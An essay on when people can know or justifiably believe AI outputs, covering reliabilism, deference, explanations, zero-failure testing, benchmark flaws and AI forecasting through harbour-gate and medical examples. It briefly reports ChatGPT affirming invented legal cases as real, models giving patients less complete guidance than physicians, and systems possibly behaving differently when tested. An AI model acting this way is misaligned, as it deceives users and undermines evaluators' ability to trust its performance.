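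$$0.99 \times 0.97 + 0.01 \times 0.50 = 0.965$$

A doctor who went by expected value could almost ignore the possibility of a malfunction, but according to Schmidt and colleagues, that possibility is part of the reason he lacks knowledge.

The argument may also rule out cases that most people count as knowledge. A doctor usually can't check a blood count from the hospital laboratory either, and few people would conclude that he never knows his patients' results when the stakes are high. A defender can answer that the laboratory's technicians test the analyser on samples with known values, so somebody would notice a fault. That answer is sensible, but it requires the third premise to cover what other people can check, as well as what the doctor can.

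In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) raises a related doubt about the first premise. He is replying to Inkeri Koskinen, who argues that human scientists can't take appropriate responsibility for the workings of opaque AI systems. Peters thinks she overlooks how similar human and AI opacity are, and he thinks science doesn't need full transparency. A doctor can't inspect a radiologist's brain either. But he can ask the radiologist what she saw, and people dispute how much he would learn from asking an AI system a similar question.

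### What changes at the harbour

The gate design also comes from an opaque system, and lives depend on it. A malfunction may even be harder to rule out than in the hospital, since the provider of a general-purpose model can change it overnight. But engineers can check the design. Once the chief engineer has recomputed the stresses from the drawings, an error in the AI system will mislead her only if she has made a matching error. Her knowledge then rests on her own calculation, so she doesn't need to see inside the system.

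The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry lists knowledge of necessary truths among the problems for the safety condition, and this problem arises in engineering calculations. Given the formula and the depths, the load on the gate had to be about 161,000 newtons per metre, so a belief in that figure couldn't have been false, even if a broken system had produced it at random. It makes more sense to ask whether the engineer's *method* could easily have given her a wrong figure.

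The surge forecast is much closer to the doctor's case, though an institution can run checks that a single user can't. The authority could test the system every morning on past storms for which it has tide-gauge readings, and a hospital could test its system on past patients whose outcomes it knows. These tests would expose a system that had broken overnight, which weakens the second premise. They wouldn't reveal an ordinary error about a rare storm or about this patient, so the third premise would largely hold. Checking is also harder for the hospital because treatment changes the outcome. If the patient has chemotherapy and stays well, nobody learns whether the cancer would otherwise have come back.

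Officials mostly know such things, if at all, through the people who did the checking, as Hardwig's account of dependence on experts allows. A NASA technical memorandum observes that people readily claim to know that complex systems are safe, but admit they know very little about it when an expert challenges them. The memorandum explains this by *epistemic contextualism*, the view that the standard for truly saying that someone "knows" something varies with the conversation. It presents safety regulation partly as a way to give regulators and the firms they regulate a common basis for knowing that a system is safe. Such a basis is useful but can still be poor. If the rules required only a correct stress calculation, everyone could agree that the gate was safe while relying on a bad surge forecast.

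### Reliable without being transparent

Juan Durán thinks people can be justified in believing an output without seeing how the system produced it. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) compares two definitions of justification. On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an output only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reason to think that this account is correct. On Durán's own view, *computational reliabilism*, a person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time. By "true" he means true enough for the purpose at hand, so his view is close to Parker's.

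His comparison is with a microscope. People have grounds to rely on one because its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, because its users know what they are looking for, and because there is a scientific community able to accept or reject what they report. Durán calls grounds like these *reliability indicators*. Durán, in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, an earlier manuscript, sorts them into three kinds, which would apply to the gate system roughly as follows:

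- *Technical robustness.* How the developers collected their data, and how they wrote, tested and maintain the system.
- *Scientific practice.* Whether the system makes proper use of established theory, here the mechanics of steel structures.
- *Social construction of reliability.* Whether structural engineers and others have come to accept it after open debate.

No single indicator guarantees reliability, and Durán doesn't say how to weigh one against another. An authority that finds excellent test scores but a divided engineering profession would have to decide for itself how much weight to give each.

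Durán's main example of why looking inside isn't enough is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 730 showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. The network scored 0.954, which is the chance that it ranks a random "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one; guessing would score 0.5. Durán reads the score as about 95% of faces correctly classified, which isn't strictly what it measures. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it hadn't simply memorised the photographs.

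Durán denies that any of this justified believing that someone was a criminal because of their face. Developers can produce high accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings, and Ptolemy's astronomy predicted well even though it got the motion of the planets wrong. Justifying the verdicts by pointing to the functions inside the network would be circular, because those functions produced the verdicts.

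The example is hard to reconcile with his definition. If the network would give true verdicts about most new faces, people would be justified by that definition in believing them. Durán doubts, though, that it would stay accurate on a larger and more varied set of photographs. The indicators are then best understood as evidence of how the system *would* perform across an appropriate range of cases. In his later chapter, Durán favours this reading over the manuscript's, which counted how often a system had been right. This reading also suits the authority better, because a new gate system has no past results to count.

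Being right "most of the time" is also a weak standard. Suppose the network correctly classified 90% of criminals and 90% of everyone else. In a set like Wu and Zhang's, where about 39% were criminals, about 85% of the people it labeled criminals would be criminals. In a town where 1% were criminals, that share would fall to about 8%, although the network would still classify 90% of people correctly.

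Durán's view is compatible with the argument about the doctor, because Durán's view concerns justified belief and the argument concerns knowledge. The man who looks at the stopped clock is justified in believing what it shows, but he doesn't know the time. Likewise, the doctor may be justified in believing the prediction without knowing that it is true. He may still know that 97% of the system's comparable predictions came true, and Hawthorne and Stanley would let him use that as a reason. Whether it is a good enough reason to withhold chemotherapy depends on how much harm would follow if the prediction were wrong.

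### The person reading the screen

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but propose extending it. (This is Michael Schmidt, not the Eva Schmidt of the cancer example.) They point out that people form beliefs by interpreting outputs, so the process that has to be reliable includes the reader. When a robot's camera display shows "door, 100%", a novice may be certain there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful.

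A user's experience can decide whether an output is good enough to act on. If a system is right 97% of the time, a novice who misreads 4% of its outputs forms a true belief about 93% of the time. An experienced user who misreads nothing and corrects half of the system's errors does so 98.5% of the time. Only the experienced user would pass the 98% threshold for installing the gate.

Their second change raises the required rate of true beliefs as the ethical stakes rise. They base this on pragmatic encroachment, which they acknowledge is controversial. An authority that rejects pragmatic encroachment can still reach a similar policy from expected value, as long as it sets the threshold according to the loss relative to the gain.

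They also argue that a theory meant to guide action must consider more than whether the system is reliable. Responsible users need reasons they can give to themselves and others. So the system's reliability wouldn't count as a reason for the official who happened to draw the one adequate system from a hat until he had evidence of it. The evidence should be more thorough when the stakes are higher.

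Most users can't gather such evidence themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt give a large role to certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards under public scrutiny. Their example is a rescue robot that the German project KIARA is developing for hazards such as dirty bombs. The robot maps radiation, but the map is designed for solid sources and could mislead a police officer in a contaminated laboratory. A certificate for the map therefore has to cover the officer's training as well as the software.

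Certifiers also need what Schmidt and Blatt call a *construction model*, a document that describes the system's main parts, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt disagree with Durán here, because they think anticipating errors requires some knowledge of a system's internals. That seems right for the gate. A system that passes its numbers to a conventional stress program will fail in different ways from one that writes the stresses directly as text, and certifiers who didn't know which kind they were testing could easily test for the wrong faults. But the provider of a general-purpose model is unlikely to have foreseen problems with steel gates, so whoever adapted the model for that job would have to supply much of the document.

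### One reason among others

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) rejects *preemptionism* for AI systems. This is the view that people should let the judgement of a recognised authority replace their own reasons instead of adding it to them. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended it on the grounds that if an authority is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion will tend to make you wrong more often. On this view, an engineer using a more reliable AI system should let its judgement replace her own. But an impressive record can lead users to assume that the system's output already accounts for everything they know. People may also fail to notice when they are relying on a bad source, because AI outputs show no hesitation or visible doubt. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict is left with no reasons of her own.

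Lange defends a *total evidence* view, on which an output is one reason to weigh with the others. A small calculation supports him. Say a design is as likely to be sound as not, the system judges correctly 95% of the time, the engineer 80%, and their errors are independent. If both call the design sound, the probability that it is sound is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.80}{0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.20} \approx 0.987$$

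If the system calls the gate sound and the engineer disagrees, the probability that it is sound falls to about 0.83. The system is still more likely to be right, so the track-record argument is correct about whom to believe. But under preemptionism the authority would assign a probability of 0.95 whether or not the engineer agreed, even though it should install the gate only if she agrees. The benefit of consulting the engineer depends on her forming her judgement before she sees the system's.

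Lange's rule is to defer by default, but to withhold or revisit deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The harbour master's knowledge about silt is a clear example of the last, and on Lange's view the authority should either give it to the system for a new assessment or weigh it themselves. The first may rule out more than it appears to. If nobody has validated a general-purpose model on steel gates, there is no presumption that the engineer should defer to it about one, and Lange himself says that few current systems would easily qualify.

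The rule is less of a total evidence view than its name implies, since it specifies when users should stop deferring, not how much weight they should give the output. A preemptionist could accept much of the list as exceptions. Lange's best objection to that position is the practical one that people must keep using their own judgement to notice the exceptions.

### Are humility, access and fair treatment necessary?

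Karnatak and colleagues assume that a system is accurate and hold that relying on it is warranted only if it meets three further requirements, which concern the system and its relation to the user. They also hold that a high score on one requirement can't make up for failure on another.

*Epistemic humility* means that the system communicates its limits in a way users can act on, and keeps doing so when pressed. ChatGPT failed at this in *Mata v. Avianca* when it confirmed that cases it had invented were real. *Epistemic access* means that users can inspect the evidence for an output, see how it supports the claim and contest it. *Resistance to epistemic injustice* means that the system doesn't discount people's knowledge because of who they are. In an audit cited by Karnatak and colleagues, Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that match résumés to jobs, changing only the applicants'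 names. The models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of the racial comparisons.

These are conditions for warranted reliance, and they look too strong as conditions for knowledge. A load cell gives no warning when it is outside its range, but an engineer can know the force from its reading because the calibration certificate states the range. Somebody has to supply the information about limits, but it needn't be the device. Access can also come from outside the system. Karnatak and colleagues allow that where a company can't disclose how its system works, other means of audit or challenge may replace disclosure. An official could then rely on an auditor's tests without inspecting the evidence for each output herself.

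Resistance to epistemic injustice has the weakest general connection with knowledge, since a system that ranks résumés unfairly may still calculate stresses correctly. But it matters when the people a system discounts know something relevant. If the system gave less weight to the maintenance crew's report of power failures because they weren't engineers, its assessment of the gate would be worse. Unequal treatment can also leave a user less informed. In IatroBench, a test described by Karnatak and colleagues, five models gave more complete guidance on the same clinical problems when the question appeared to come from a physician rather than a patient. An official might similarly get a less complete answer about the gate than her engineer would.

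All three are still worth asking for in a tool, especially when no certifier vouches for it. An accurate tool doesn't necessarily have them. Karnatak and colleagues cite a medical benchmark, MetaMedQA, on which models that did well on standard questions couldn't reliably recognise when the correct answer was missing from the options.

### What an explanation is evidence of

Many people hope that explanations will solve the problem of opacity. Durán describes LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a complex system's behaviour around a single case. If a system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and headache supported the prediction, while the absence of fatigue counted against it. A language model can also explain its answers in words, but that explanation is itself an output and may not describe what produced the answer.

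A *post-hoc* explanation, which a person or program produces after the fact, can be an argument about the gate or a report about the system. The argument might be that the gate will hold because the steel can bear more than the greatest stress on it. The report might be that the system chose this plate because of the wave load. An engineer can check the argument even if the system reached its answer in some other way.

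Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) similarly argue, in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, that such explanations can improve users' understanding of how a system behaves, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions, even when the explanations don't reproduce the system's exact reasoning. *Critical Engagement* goes further and suggests that doctors can engage with AI models as they might with human colleagues, assessing the models' reasons and revising their own views. This works well when a doctor can test those reasons against what she knows. It is riskier to treat a convincing explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

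*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes language models that take the right action but give a faulty explanation for it. It compares these successes to Gettier cases and warns against relying on systems that succeed by luck. A user who saw only the correct answer could not detect the problem, so a faulty explanation is useful evidence against a system even when its answer is right.

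A plausible explanation is much stronger evidence that a design is sound if someone has checked it. Suppose 97% of a system's designs are sound, and it writes plausible explanations for 95% of the sound designs and 90% of the unsound ones. Seeing a plausible explanation raises the probability that a design is sound only to about 97.2%. If an engineer checks these explanations and finds no fault in 95% of those for sound designs but only 20% of those for unsound ones, her approval raises the probability to about 99.4%.

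She can also test whether the explanation accurately describes how the system reached its answer. If the stated reason for the plate's thickness is the wave load, she can give the system the same problem with half the wave load. If the thickness stays the same, the wave load probably didn't determine it, unless some other requirement, such as an allowance for rust, sets a minimum. She should run each version several times to allow for chance variation.

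## Track records: tests and resolved forecasts

An engineer who checks the explanation for a gate's design learns about that gate, but to learn about the system that designed it, she mostly has to look at how the system's other outputs turned out. If 150 of its designs were sound, that is evidence about the 151st, provided all 151 come from the same system and answer the same kind of question. Reliability engineers have worked out how much can be inferred from a record with no failures.

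### How many successes are enough

Suppose independent engineers analyse *n* of the system's gate designs and find every one sound. Let *q* be the failure rate that the authority wants to rule out. If the system really failed at rate *q*, each design would pass with probability 1 − *q*, and all *n* would pass with probability $(1-q)^n$. A worse system would be even less likely to get through. The authority chooses a small number *a* and demands enough trials to keep that probability at or below it:

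$$(1-q)^n \le a$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-q) \le \ln a$. Since $\ln(1-q)$ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln a}{\ln(1-q)}$$

The authority can then claim with confidence 1 − *a* that the failure rate is below *q*. At 95% confidence, *a* is 0.05.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
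| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

For small rates, dividing three by *q* gives nearly the same answers. The 2% row matches the authority's threshold of 0.98 for installing a gate.

"95% confidence" means that a system that fails 2% of the time or more would pass the test at most one time in twenty. People easily misread it as a 95% chance that the system is good enough. If twenty providers each submit a system that fails exactly 2% of the time, about one of them will get through 149 trials without a failure by luck, and that provider will probably advertise the result.

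A Bayesian calculation gives a different number. Someone who starts out thinking all failure rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely, and then sees *n* successes in *n* trials, should put the probability of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 49 clean trials, this is already just over 0.98. This probability is an average over all the failure rates the system might have, which is what the expected-value calculation needs, but unlike the stricter figure of 149, it depends on the starting assumption.

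Either way, the cost is high. If each trial needs an independent analysis at £0.1 million, 149 trials would cost £14.9 million, but the authority stands to save only £2 million by installing a sound gate. The authority would do better to pay for one analysis of the gate it wants. A provider that sells designs to hundreds of harbours could spread the cost of the trials across them.

The formula also assumes that all 149 designs pass. If one fails, the authority can't discard that result and continue. To allow for one failure, it must decide to do so beforehand and test 236 designs. The provider also can't correct the fault and keep the 148 successes, because the correction may have introduced a new fault.

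Eliminating one kind of error to pass a zero-failure test can also increase another kind. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-service tills. It raises the estimated age required for approval until the software approves no under-18s in the test. In a simulation with 600 under-18s, that threshold was 26.9, and the software sent about 29% of the adults to a shop assistant for a manual check. The paper warns that setting the threshold after seeing the results may make the software look more reliable than it is. Similarly, a gate-checking system could reject every unsound gate in a test by rejecting nearly all gates.

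Developers often check test results as they go instead of fixing the length of the test in advance, and anyone who stops as soon as the results look good will overstate what they have shown. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a stopping rule that stays valid however often the developer checks. The rule puts an upper limit on the chance that the next output will fail in a way nobody has seen yet. The classic way to estimate such a chance, also used for undiscovered animal species, is to divide the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of observations. Suppose 200 test designs include eight bad ones. Six mix up two ways of measuring depth, and the other two each have a different fault. The estimated chance that the next design has a new kind of fault is then 2 in 200, or 1%. It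 is useful to know this separately from the overall failure rate because an engineer can check every design for the depth mistake but has no specific check for a fault that nobody has thought of.

### What the formula takes for granted

The trials have to resemble the questions that the authority will ask, in roughly the same proportions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls the distribution of demands and conditions in actual use the *operational profile*, and argues that a system has no single reliability independent of that profile. In an evaluation Zhao cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions were of the first kind and 20% of the second, the model would answer about 84% correctly. With the opposite mix, it would answer about 62% correctly.

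A long list of corrected faults is poor evidence of reliability because some faults cause failures far more often than others. In a study of nine large IBM software products, Edward Adams found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao points out that removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that shows up every five years would prevent 0.2. Testers hunting for faults sensibly pick strange and difficult cases, so their failure count doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user will meet a failure unless they know how common each kind of case is in use and reweight the results.

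The profile also includes small differences in wording. Zhao cites an experiment in which formatting changes that preserved the meaning shifted the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old and small, and the accuracy of larger ones may vary less. Even so, if testers typed every question in one tidy format and the authority's engineers paste in their emails, the record comes from a different use than the engineers'.

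The formula also requires independent trials. Suppose a provider tests 150 designs, made up of fifteen slight variations on each of ten basic gates. If a system that gets one variation right tends to get the others right, most of the 150 successes add little evidence beyond the first success for each gate. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group, a standard correction for clustered samples reduces the 150 trials to the equivalent of about 19 independent ones. Nineteen successes rule out only a failure rate above about 15%.

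Someone also has to recognise a failure when it happens. If the engineers who judge the trials miss half of the unsound designs, 149 passes show only that the rate of *noticed* failures is below 2%, so the true rate could be close to 4%. The record is even weaker evidence if the engineers make the same mistakes as the system, such as leaving out breaking waves.

Finally, the system has to stay the same, and a language model system can change even when its version name doesn't. Zhao's list of what must stay fixed includes the hidden instructions that the provider adds to each request, the documents the system can search, its filters and the rules that route a question to one model or another. He suggests writing out the claim with all its conditions. For the authority, the adequacy claim for one context of use might read: "With 95% confidence, this version, given drawings in our standard form,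 produces unsound designs for steel gates up to ten metres wide less than 2% of the time; the claim lapses if the version or the form changes."

### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

A 2% failure rate would be intolerable for a system that acts every day without anyone checking it. Civil aircraft regulators have asked for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that limit, a fleet of a thousand aircraft flying for thirty years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

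Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by running the system and watching. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider the best possible news, a test in which nothing goes wrong. They show that someone with no prior view of the failure rate, who has watched software run for $t_0$ hours without a failure, should put the probability that it will run for another *t* hours at

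$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the software that closes the harbour gate has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. Establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires first observing a billion failure-free hours, which takes about 114,000 years, or 114 years with a thousand copies running side by side.

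Finding and fixing faults along the way doesn't get around this, because the frequent faults turn up first and each later one takes longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, testing had taken 22 times as long as the average time to the next failure when that average reached 289 units, and 70 times as long when it reached 1,054.

An obvious reply is that engineers know more about a system than its test results. Littlewood and Strigini go through the other evidence and find that each kind helps less than one would hope:

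- *A good development method.* If a firm's last ten products all met the requirement, the formula for *n* successes in *n* trials gives the next one a probability of 11/12. That is far from near-certainty, and the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters.
- *Two systems built separately.* If their failures were independent, two systems that each failed once in a thousand demands would fail together once in a million. Experiments with separately written programs found much less improvement, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.
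- *Mathematical proof.* A proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and the description can be wrong.

Combining the evidence raises confidence somewhat, but in their view not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the requirement. Someone who expects a million hours without failure after testing for a thousand must have more or less believed that before the test began.

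Their argument is sometimes quoted as if it set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they deny having set one and call it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. Engineers can make much stronger claims about a few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system than about a national air traffic network. They also grant that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. An AI system could produce 300,000 gate designs in a short time, and a conventional program could check them all at little cost. But the result would depend on whether that program is right and whether the 300,000 invented sites resemble real harbours, and more trials wouldn't settle either question.

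Littlewood and Strigini defend putting probabilities on design faults against some engineers who think the numbers tempt people into self-deception. They reply that these critics want better practices, and that nobody can say which practices are better without some view of how often the resulting systems will fail. They advise designing the surrounding system so that no one has to depend on an extreme claim about the software's reliability. They cite British nuclear guidance of the time, under which safety analysts could never assume that critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. At the harbour, a hand-operated winch and a second way of closing the gate would do more good than another year of testing.

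### What published scores leave out

Most published scores come from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. According to Zhao, a benchmark can support a reliability claim if someone shows that its tasks match the intended use. By itself, though, average accuracy on a benchmark measures capability, while reliability concerns dependable performance over a stated period and under stated conditions (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that industries such as aviation and nuclear power expect repeatable behaviour, known kinds of failure and limits on the harm a failure can do. An average score doesn't show whether a system meets these expectations.

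A headline figure for an AI model's ability can change greatly with the success rate it assumes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. A manager who reads only the first figure might give the model a task that would take a person nearly five hours, which the model would fail about half the time.

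Both rates are far below 98%. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, and extending the curve through those two points to 98% gives the model a horizon of about 22 seconds. That estimate is unreliable because it lies far beyond the two points, and because success at very high rates depends on rare failures that a few hundred tasks can't measure well. Still, it shows that a 50% horizon implies little about work in which one failure in fifty is too many.

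The figures above come from METR's original set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expands the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, the same model's 50% horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. Newer models have since scored well above Opus 4.5. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning it has too few hard tasks left to measure stronger models.

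Benchmark scoring can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, on which a model scores a point if its fix passes automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because the audit covered only problems that models often failed, but at least 82 of the 500 were faulty. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The faulty tests lowered models' scores and the earlier exposure raised them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. A difference of a few points between two models on such a benchmark may therefore reflect how much of it each one has memorised.

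*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined how 200 papers from leading conferences on language and computer vision reported their results. Most gave a single figure without error bars, and the most common measures took little account of which kind of error a model made. That may be acceptable for comparing two learning methods, but it isn't enough for deciding whether to use a system on the gate's welds, where passing a faulty weld is much worse than rejecting a sound one. Two classifiers that each get 98 of 100 welds right have the same accuracy, even if one wrongly rejects two sound welds and the other passes two cracked ones.

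Systems may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them.

### Testing AI as drugs are tested

Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this to argue that opacity need not rule out medical AI. In both cases, he thought, theory is a weak guide and the evidence is largely associations, such as between taking a drug and getting better. Researchers deal with this by testing drugs in randomised trials, so perhaps they could test AI the same way.

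In a Swedish breast cancer screening study of 80,033 women, researchers randomly assigned each woman's scans either to two human readers or to one human reader working with an AI system. In the early results, the two groups had similar cancer detection rates, and the staff using AI had considerably less work. A trial like this measures how well people do *with* the system, which is usually what a hospital wants to know.

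Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, think the comparison is helpful but deny that it shows trials will work for AI because they work for drugs. They take it as a source of research strategy. On the account of drug development that they adopt, a molecule isn't a treatment on its own. It becomes one when researchers have found out the dose, the timing, the patients it helps and the patients it harms, so a good series of trials produces that information along with the drug. Developers of AI systems should likewise produce a documented set of conditions under which their system works. Ratti and Zuchowski sort these into three groups:

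- *The boundaries of reliability*: who used the system, on what equipment and with what data.
- *Performance*: how developers measured success, and why they chose that measure and that balance between kinds of error.
- *Function*: what the system is for, and the evidence that its output serves that purpose.

They explain the last by borrowing a distinction between what a device does and what people want from it. An electric screwdriver turns screws, and its owner wants to hang a painting. Similarly, a system might correctly predict the water level at an upstream tide gauge when the duty officer wants to know the level at the gate.

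They also distinguish two kinds of reliability. A system has *ensemble-reliability* if it works in the conditions its developers documented, and *use-reliability* if the documentation lets someone tell whether it will work in a new place. The authority needs use-reliability. For example, a provider's test report might describe excellent results on gates in fresh water. An engineer could see from that description that the tests don't cover salt corrosion, but she couldn't if the report gave only the success rate.

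This proposal is more practical than a general call for trials, but it leaves the user with the hardest judgement, which is whether the tested cases are enough like their own. A doctor makes a similar judgement when comparing a patient with the people in a trial, but it is easier for her because human bodies are broadly alike and a molecule stays the same for decades. Comparing a harbour with the provider's test sites is much harder for an engineer, for the same reasons that a language model is harder to certify than a load cell.

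Trials also need many cases when failures are rare. Suppose engineers produce unsound gate designs 3% of the time without an AI system and 1% of the time with one. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that improvement would need more than 750 designs in each group. Unlike screening programmes, builders of flood barriers can't supply that many cases.

### Scoring forecasts

The authority can't check a surge forecast before acting on it, but it can examine how earlier forecasts from the same source turned out. A single result shows little, since a flood doesn't refute a forecast that gave it a 20% chance. Over many forecasts, the authority can check *calibration*, such as whether events given a 20% chance happened about a fifth of the time.

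Calibration isn't enough, because a forecaster can achieve it by always giving the average. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling one occasion from another. It is the average squared difference between the probability given and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the forecast probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always gives 50% scores 0.25.

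Suppose ten storms reach the harbour, and four of them look dangerous on the weather map. In three of those four, the water passes four metres. In the other six storms it doesn't. Three forecasters gave these probabilities that it would:

| Forecaster | Four dangerous-looking storms | Other six storms | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| B | 75% | 0% | 0.075 |
| C | 95% | 5% | 0.0925 |

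A and B are both perfectly calibrated on these ten storms, but A's forecasts are useless for deciding when to close the gate. C tells the storms apart as well as B does but scores worse because of overconfidence. Of the four storms to which B gave a probability of 0.75, the three that passed four metres each add (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 to B's total, and the one that didn't adds 0.75² = 0.5625. Dividing the total of 0.75 by ten gives B's score of 0.075. Ten storms are far too few to rank real forecasters.

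The Brier score barely distinguishes good forecasts of rare disasters from bad ones. If an event has a true chance of 1 in 200 a year, a forecaster who gives 0.5% every year will score 0.004975 on average, and one who always gives 0% will score 0.005. Detecting that difference of 0.000025 would take a very large number of forecasts, even though the second forecaster would advise the authority not to build a barrier.

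### AI weather models

Weather forecasters build up a record faster than almost anyone, because they make thousands of forecasts a day and learn the outcome within two weeks. Traditional models calculate the weather from the laws of physics. Since about 2022, researchers have instead trained AI models on decades of past weather. In a 2023 comparison, Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of the measures. The Centre has run its own AI model alongside the physics-based one since February 2025. In early comparisons from the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, a newer DeepMind model predicted where storms would go much more accurately than the main American physics-based model.

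The evidence is less encouraging for storms worse than any in the records, which the harbour authority cares about most. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained one copy of the AI model FourCastNet on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without the strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5). They then tested both on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The copy trained without strong storms couldn't forecast them accurately. Yet its accuracy on global weather as a whole was about the same as the other copy's, so an authority that looked only at average scores would have missed this weakness.

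However, copies whose training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean region showed some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. A model may therefore be able to forecast a storm worse than any on the harbour's record, if other coasts have had storms that strong.

The problem isn't confined to FourCastNet, which was an early model. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), compared GraphCast and other leading AI models with the European Centre's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model was more accurate at nearly every forecast range. The AI models tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be, and their errors on heat and cold were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin. I would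 expect this of systems that learn from examples, whereas the physics-based model's equations still hold in weather that nobody has seen.

A good record supports using an AI model to decide when to close the gate in an ordinary winter storm, but gives much less support for using it to choose the height of the barrier. For the rare storm in between, the authority could also run a physics-based model and close the gate if either model predicts a dangerous level, though this would cause some needless closures.

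### Forecasting political and economic events

Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence of how well language models answer questions such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates or a ceasefire will hold. Researchers can't reliably test a model on past events, because its training data may include the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench avoids this problem by using only questions about future events and scoring the forecasts as the outcomes become known.

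In October 2025 the institute reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. The best models had already surpassed the members of the public who took part. The institute extrapolated the trend and estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. If progress has continued at that rate, the best current systems are now close to the best human forecasters on questions of this type.

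Results on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, were similar but showed a larger gap. In its tournament for the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters clearly beat the combined forecasts of the best AI entrants. That summer, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a Metaculus contest with more than 500 participants. The systems in both results are now more than a year old.

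An official whose question resembles those in the tournaments and will resolve within months therefore has good reason to take a leading system's probability seriously. She should check whether the track record belongs to the system she is using. Tournament entrants often combine several models with their own search tools and average many answers, which is different from asking a chatbot once.

### Forecasts without a usable record

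The authority's most important forecasts are about the next fifty years, and no AI system has a record at that range. A system that started making twenty-year forecasts today would have no results until 2046, when it would probably no longer be in use. Its record on six-month forecasts is weak evidence of how accurate its long-range forecasts are, because next month's sea level depends mostly on tides and weather, while the level in 2076 depends on ice sheets and how much carbon dioxide people emit.

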